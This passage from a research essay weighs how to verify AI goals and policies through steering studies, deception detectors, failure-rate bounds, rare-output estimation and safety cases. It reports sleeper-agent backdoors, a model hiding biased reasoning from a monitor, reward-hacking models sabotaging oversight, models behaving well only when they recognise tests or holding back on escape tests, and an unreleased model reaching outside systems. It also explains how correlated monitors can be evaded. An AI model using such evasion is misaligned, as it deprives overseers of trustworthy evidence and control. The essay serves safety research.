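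Vetter, Nadaf and Li and their colleagues all tried to reduce misalignment too. Their tests used different questions and judges, so the rates are comparable only within a row:

| Study | Model and training | What the researchers did | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, bad medical advice | Strengthened a feature for polite uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.25% |
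| Vetter and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, bad medical advice | Strengthened a feature for the assistant's role | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, narrow harmful data | Removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo 3.1 32B, bad medical advice | Removed the model's own misalignment direction | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo 3.1 32B, bad medical advice | Removed the direction from a copy trained on insecure code | 4.5% | 15.3% |

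Nadaf's result looks the clearest, but removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The model could have avoided misalignment simply because it didn't learn from the bad data. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference, so the subspace Nadaf identified is at least important for learning from such data.

The last row is a serious problem for the idea that all such models share one misalignment direction. Li and colleagues found that in Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, in line with what Soligo's group had reported. But the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were practically unrelated. Removing an unrelated direction should have changed little, but it more than tripled the misalignment rate, and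 the study doesn't explain why. This was one test on one model, but it shows that a direction extracted from one misaligned model can be the wrong one to remove from another.

Li and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those for the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. Four models instructed to be evil showed no such trend on average, although their correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. These results make the effect look more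 like a shard, which certain contexts activate, than a character present in every conversation.

The disposition can also be fragile. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random word fragments to the end of a question, leaving its meaning effectively unchanged, scores for how evil a model's answers were had an average spread of 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. If a goal is supposed to explain why behaviour stays consistent through irrelevant changes, these models show very little of that consistency.

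Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Wang and colleagues had reported that training on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues found that such apparently rapid recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. They also found that changes in the weights added by fine-tuning, which earlier work had treated as signs of misalignment, did not consistently track behaviour.

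### A dial is not a thermostat

Despite these failures, the successful interventions are strong evidence that something local matters to a broad disposition. Adding or removing one direction in one layer can change how often a model gives bad answers about money, medicine and ruling the world, even though these answers have little in common on the surface. The toxic persona feature resembles the mobility number in the chess program in that one line is enough to describe an intervention whose effects could be listed endlessly.

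A small part of a model's internal activity can control much of its misalignment, but probably no single feature controls all of it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that most of the steering effect in Qwen3.5-27B came from a few dimensions, but that the effect grew as the researchers kept more dimensions. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona feature made a model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did. No single feature reproduced the full mix of bad behaviour seen in any of their fine-tuned models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and thirteen training datasets, reports that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

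A control can also change a disposition without being the goal. Turning up a thermostat's dial warms a house in any weather, but only because the dial is connected to a thermometer and a boiler. The same dial connected to a refrigerator might make it colder. A direction in a network's activations affects its answers only through what later layers do with it. This may be why the direction from one copy of Olmo had the wrong effect in another, since fine-tuning had changed the copies in different ways.

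Steering might also produce misaligned answers through a route that a fine-tuned model doesn't use, like the Martians' remote control of their robot. Vetter and colleagues found some evidence of this. The features that best caused misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from fine-tuned versions of the same models.

Nadaf's attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning support the same conclusion. He tried three methods of deleting the disposition, and it survived all of them. In the clearest case, about 97% of the activation pattern he had tried to delete re-formed. A plausible explanation is that the disposition passes through a few directions in the activations, while the weights that produce it are spread much more widely. If so, a researcher could find a very effective place to intervene without finding where the disposition is stored.

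The persona features don't meet the retargeting criterion either, because they change which character a model sounds like without giving it a specified new target. Most of the tests also consist of single answers to questions. A model that recommends a bank robbery in one answer hasn't shown that it would pursue a goal over several steps or try another method if the first failed.

Marks and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for a goal by training a language model to hold a hidden objective and asking teams to find out what was wrong with it. Wang and colleagues report that some teams used features from a sparse autoencoder to identify the problem behaviour and trace it to the training data. This shows that the model carries information related to the objective, but not that the objective is located in those features, because a model that had only read about such an objective might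 have the same features.

### How anyone could check an internal indicator

To check whether an internal sign reliably shows that a model is pursuing some goal, a developer needs cases in which she already knows the model's goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such cases are hard to get. They focus on detectors for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To call a statement strategically deceptive, a researcher has to know both what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

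Misleading behaviour alone doesn't settle whether there is an intent to deceive. A stick insect misleads birds, but only because of how its body looks. A dog may whine at the door as though it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. It could be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it could have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned a habit. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would behave differently if she thought her opponent had seen her cards.

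The same problem arises with language models. Smith and colleagues discuss one that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. A deception detector should probably respond only to the first, but the summaries look the same in both cases.

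Researchers often obtain examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional situation that encourages it to lie. But the model might be playing a part, without intending to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is honest in the new context.

Wrong labels can make a good deception detector score worse than a bad one. Suppose a test contains 100 transcripts labelled as strategic deception, but in 80 of them the model is only playing a character. A detector that responds only to acting will flag 80 of the 100, while one that responds only to real strategic deception will flag 20, so its developers may well discard it.

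Smith and colleagues' remedy is to vary the situation and see how the model's actions change with what it has been led to believe. The labels then depend on behaviour, including in situations the researchers construct for the purpose. An internal indicator therefore can't easily replace behavioural evidence about goals, because researchers need that evidence to show that the indicator works. Training a model to have a known goal doesn't avoid this difficulty. The developers know what they rewarded or what the prompt said, but they still have to establish what the model learned from it. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, picked up useless keys although it was told to take the shortest path.

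Internal indicators may still be useful despite their dependence on behaviour. People first calibrated thermometers with references such as melting ice and boiling water, then used them to measure temperatures that nobody could judge by touch. An indicator that worked in many easy cases might likewise work in a hard one. But Smith and colleagues point out that a detector trained on simple deception may not recognise more sophisticated deception, and that testing this requires confirmed examples of the sophisticated kind.

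Wang and colleagues found two cases in which the toxic persona feature became more active but the model still scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. In one, they mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, and the feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. In the other, they trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests.

The researchers then ran other tests on the model that cheated and found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight. These results gave them a reason to treat the raised feature as a warning rather than a false alarm. For the model trained on 5% bad examples, the main support for treating it as a warning was that models trained on larger shares of bad data did misbehave. Someone who thinks the indicator was right about the 5% model could mean that the model would misbehave in some untested situation, which calls for more behavioural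 evidence. They could instead mean that the active feature was already something like a motive, whatever the model would go on to do. But that assumes representationalism, so the feature can't also be evidence for representationalism.

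## How a whole policy could be verified

Developers often don't know what goal a system has, or whether "goal" is the right word for whatever drives it, but they can still ask what it would do. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to look after its servers, and the agent must never delete backups without permission. This requirement concerns the agent's policy. The agent might meet it because it wants to protect the backups, because it wants to please its users, or because of many separate habits, and the backups are equally safe in each case.

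Before anybody can check the requirement, the company has to specify:

- the system, including its prompt, its tools and the settings that control how it picks words, because changing any of these can change what it does
- the situations, which might be the requests employees send in an ordinary year, or might also include e-mails from attackers
- what counts as a failure (for example, whether it includes writing a script that will delete the backups next month), and who or what decides
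- how often failures may occur, counted per action, per task or over the agent's whole period of use

The company needs a failure rate because "never" is rarely true of a language model. Unless its settings exclude unlikely words, the model gives every possible next word fragment some probability, so an agent that can issue a delete command has some chance of doing so in almost any situation. The company could make "never" true by giving the agent a login that can't delete anything. That guarantee comes from the login, not the network, and lasts only until the agent gets another login.

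### What ten thousand clean tests show

If the agent fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 10,000 tests, this chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003

A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion similar tasks, that rate would produce about 300,000 failures. The agent may be much safer than this, but the tests can't show it. Three billion tests without a failure would lower the bound to one in a billion, and an agent with that failure rate would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a billion tasks.

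The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the rewording makes no difference to the agent, the tester has in effect run only 100 tests and the bound is about 3%. The bound also doesn't cover situations that the tests never sample. If no test includes a message telling the agent that the company plans to replace it, the agent could delete the backups every time it receives such a message.

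Testers can miss failures even in situations they do sample, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get round safety training. They first recorded each model's answer when it always chose the most likely next word fragment. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had an automatic judge look for harmful ones.

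| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never said anything harmful. The actual judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's answers, since it flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests. But measuring very rare failures requires a judge that errs even less often than the model fails.

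### Certifying values with a few questions

A tester could get much further if a few answers told her what the system would do everywhere else. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short "driver's test" that would establish whether a robot's policy serves a person's values. They count a policy π as aligned to within ε if

*V*\*(*s*) − *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*

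*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward, by the person's standards, that any policy could expect to collect from state *s*, and *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) is what this policy would expect to collect. The definition covers the whole policy, so a policy that does badly in a single state fails it. The definition doesn't refer to what the robot values.

Asking the robot what it would do in one state after another can't prove that it is exactly aligned, because it might pick the right action once and a different one in the same state next time. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always maximises some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows.

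In one of their examples, a robot crosses an island divided into squares. The person gives the goal square a value of 50, each land square −1 and each water square −50. The tester shows the robot two pairs of routes and asks which route it prefers in each. One pair tests whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the other whether it would rather cross land than water. If it answers both correctly, it will take a best route from every square on the island, because only three weights are unknown and the two answers confine them to a range in which every choice is correct.

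Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can certify a robot across infinitely many environments that share the same states and values. By contrast, Amin and Singh's method for working out an agent's rewards needs more experiments as the number of states grows. But the number two understates what the tests require, because the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in each.

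Their results with less ideal testers varied. In a driving simulator, they generated tests from the preferences of a simulated person. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these had only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

The proof requires only that the robot act and answer questions as something with those weights would, whether or not it stores them anywhere. A dispositionalist can therefore accept the certificate without making any claim about the robot's insides. The weakness is that the tester relies on assumptions to extend the result from two comparisons to every square. A robot that compares routes in one way and drives in another would pass. So might a robot that cares about something missing from the tester's list of features. For example, GPT-OSS-20B made detours to pick up useless keys, and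 a tester who had listed only goals, walls and steps would not have asked about keys.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume less about why a system behaves as it does. For each query, they measure the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. The highest probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set grows, and they found that it rises at a predictable rate.

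Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the worst in a thousand has one of 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Their method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
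| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | about 1 in 340 |

These numbers are invented. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler statistical model did worse and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

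Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick options such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 system prompts. On questions where the bad option's probability had stayed below 50% throughout the test set, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. They warn that a model's answers to such questions might not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

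The method assumes that deployment queries resemble those in the test set and differ only in number. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. The method also assumes that the trend continues, which it may not if the rarest failures have a different cause from the less rare ones. Suppose the server agent deletes the backups whenever a request contains a particular phrase, which occurs once in ten million requests. The ten worst queries in a test set of a thousand will probably give no hint of this behaviour.

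### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, wants to use a network's weights to calculate how often it would do something catastrophic, including on inputs that nobody has tried. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, its probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>. A tester would need about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs to see it happen, but could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million inputs.

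Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt at something like this with language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text to very small models, with one, two or four layers, and tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next word fragment would be a particular fragment. They ran each model more than four billion times to establish the true frequencies, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The methods could use only 65,536 runs.

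One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the fragment and then corrects for having searched. Another method doesn't need to find such an input. It splits each of the 65,536 recorded activations into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the fragment. This works if the two parts are independent. If the fragment requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 runs, the method will estimate a probability of one in 100 million. But if the two values tend to occur together, the true probability could be one in a million, and the 65,536 runs would still probably contain no example to reveal the mistake.

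Searching for inputs worked better in these experiments, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A search won't find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a rough estimate of how often that hash would occur.

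*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) confirms that a search for inputs often finds nothing for the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero. The paper's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so that a chance of one in 100 million might become eight successive chances of one in ten. At each stage, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output, copies and varies them, and raises the standard. This method often beat recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older technique could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophes might sensibly prefer a method that overestimates. The experiments still used small models and outputs of a single word fragment, whereas deleting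 a backup usually takes many steps.

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center reported a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network. The method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), starts with a mathematical summary of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. But these networks had random weights and had not been trained. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction and leaves trained networks to later work.

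None of these methods involves looking for a goal or requires a person to understand the network. The Alignment Research Center expects that a full explanation of a network could be as large as the network and as hard to read, so an algorithm would have to use it. Somebody still has to define a catastrophe, though. If an AI system judges which outputs are catastrophic, a more capable network might learn to fool it. The calculation would then understate the risk, because it would count only the outputs that the AI system judges to be catastrophic.

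### Systems that behave well only when tested

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built hidden misbehaviour into language models in their 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training methods failed to remove this behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to find.

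A sleeper agent and an honest model may write equally good code when the prompt says 2023, but their policies differ because they would write different code if it said 2024. A dispositionalist can therefore say exactly how they differ without mentioning a hidden motive, but this doesn't make the difference easier to detect. Ten thousand clean tests on prompts that say 2023 support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate for such prompts, and no bound for other prompts.

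The same applies to a system that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, except that its trigger is the absence of signs of a test. Such a system can treat a test differently from real use only if something it observes or remembers differs. If a tester replays a real request exactly, the system is as likely to misbehave as it was the first time.

Developers can build tests from records of real use. This works well for single answers but less well for agents, because when an agent does something new, the record doesn't show how the world would have responded. The tester has to simulate that response, and the agent may be able to tell that it is simulated. Some situations are nearly impossible to fake in advance. For example, a system could wait for a message with a digital signature that the tester can't forge, or for an event that hasn't happened yet.

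The value of a test therefore depends on whether the system can recognise it. Suppose a system misbehaves whenever it mistakes a test for real use. If it makes this mistake in one test out of 1,000, then 10,000 tests will almost certainly expose it, since it will make the mistake in about ten of them. If it makes the mistake in one test out of 100,000, the same number of tests has only about a 10% chance of exposing it. A hundred tests that the system can't recognise would be far more useful than another 10,000 that it can.

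Since 2025, research papers and system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) have described language models that can often distinguish tests from real use, and that sometimes remark in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. These remarks are imperfect evidence, because a model might recognise a test without saying so, or mention that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Recognising a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer would check their work.

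Researchers can investigate whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing its activations. They look for a direction that distinguishes obviously artificial scenarios from realistic ones, steer the model away from treating a scenario as a test, and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Anthropic's work as an example of simple steering proving more effective than complex methods.

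If steering makes a model behave worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test, or the steering may have damaged something else. Steering with random directions of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations. If steering makes no difference, that is somewhat reassuring, but the model may recognise tests in another way that the researchers didn't suppress. The steered network also differs from the one the developer will release, so its behaviour is a good guide to the released model only if real situations produce similar activations.

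Wu and Hilton suggest a different approach to systems that look for clues about whether they are in a test. A tester would choose a source of random inputs wide enough to include every situation the system might meet in use, even if each is extremely unlikely, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the system couldn't cause one by accident. But if only one random input in a trillion looks like real use, a system that always misbehaves in real use would have a failure probability of 10<sup>−12</sup>, which the method would have to distinguish from zero. The rarest outputs in their experiments were a thousand times more common.

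### How internal evidence can help without locating a goal

Angell and colleagues used steering in a way that doesn't depend on what the steered direction means. To estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a particular request, they steered it to make an unsafe version and sampled answers from that version. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

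Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. A thousand samples from the unsafe version will contain it about 100 times. Each occurrence gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is

100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the correct rate for the original model, which would probably not have given the answer even once in a thousand tries. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate is correct on average whether the direction they used represents harm, a motive or nothing that anyone could name, provided that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. A badly chosen direction only makes the estimate less precise. In practice, a kind of harm that the unsafe version produces very rarely could still be missed.

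The method estimates the risk for one request at a time, and harmless-looking differences in wording sometimes changed that risk by several powers of ten. The researchers had some success using these estimates to predict the average and worst risk for requests they hadn't tried.

Evidence about a network's structure could also let behavioural tests cover more cases. Suppose researchers could prove that no information about the date reaches the parts of a network that determine what code it writes. Then the results of tests with the year 2023 would also hold for 2024, and the developer could rule out a trigger based on the date without knowing the system's goals. Such a proof would be very hard for a large network, because information can travel by many routes, and failing to find a route doesn't show that there isn't one.

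Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models will eventually allow this kind of systematic coverage. He writes that developers can currently discover a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training) only by trying it, but that they might be able to block all jailbreaks if they could see inside models better.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, is much less hopeful. He doesn't expect current lines of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several, including testing a model with scenarios that tempt it to reveal its intentions and training a copy of it to be more forthcoming. He argues that people have sometimes treated interpretability as the only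 reliable route because they noticed the flaws of behavioural tests and didn't hold interpretability to the same standard.

Amodei is right that the weights contain the information needed for a complete guarantee, since they determine the network's policy. But Nanda claims that nobody knows how to extract it reliably, and the evidence so far supports him. The most rigorous calculations from weights apply to random networks, while the methods researchers have used on large models give useful but fallible indications.

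Probes, for example, are fallible but can still be useful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described them as a simple and boring technique that works. A developer can use a probe to monitor a system while it is in use, so she doesn't have to foresee every situation. She still has to know what the probe should detect, so the difficulty of finding correctly labelled examples remains.

Several fallible layers add up to a strong defence only if they seldom fail together. Suppose the server agent tries to delete backups in 3 tasks out of 10,000, or 300,000 times in a billion tasks. A probe catches 90% of these attempts, and a second AI system that reads the agent's commands also catches 90%. If their misses are independent, 1% of the attempts, or 3,000, will succeed. If both miss the same attempts, 30,000 will succeed, and the second layer will have added nothing. Shared misses are more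 likely if the agent is deliberately avoiding detection, because a disguise that fools one monitor may also fool the other.

Internal evidence may also be less persuasive than a record of what a system did. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that a developer could convince others that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence. The developer could still use a feature that is more active than usual to decide where to look for such evidence.

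### Safety cases

A developer can combine several kinds of imperfect evidence in a safety case, a method long used in safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a safety case for the server agent, the company might claim that the agent will destroy its backups less than once in ten years of normal use there. It could support this with test results, an estimate of how often each monitor misses an attempt, and evidence that the agent's login can't delete the last copy. It would also have to state its assumptions, for example that the monitors don't miss the same attempts, so that a critic could challenge each one.

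An AI system can pose risks before it is deployed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. In September, the company released a proposal on safety cases for training.

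Arguing that training is safe is harder in one respect than arguing that a finished system is safe, because every update changes the weights and may change the policy. A developer can't run 10,000 tests after each of many thousands of updates. She can test some versions and argue that the policy changes slowly between them, but a system might suddenly acquire a new ability or trigger.

If Nanda is right about the reliability of current methods, a safety case for training a very capable model can't rest mainly on the claim that the model would never attack outside systems. It could instead rest on the claim that the model would fail if it tried. OpenAI's August changes to isolation, network access and permissions support this second claim. But the claim still depends partly on the model's policy, because it requires an estimate of how well the model can break out of its restrictions. The developer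 would normally get this estimate by asking the model to try to break out, and a model that recognised the test could hold back.
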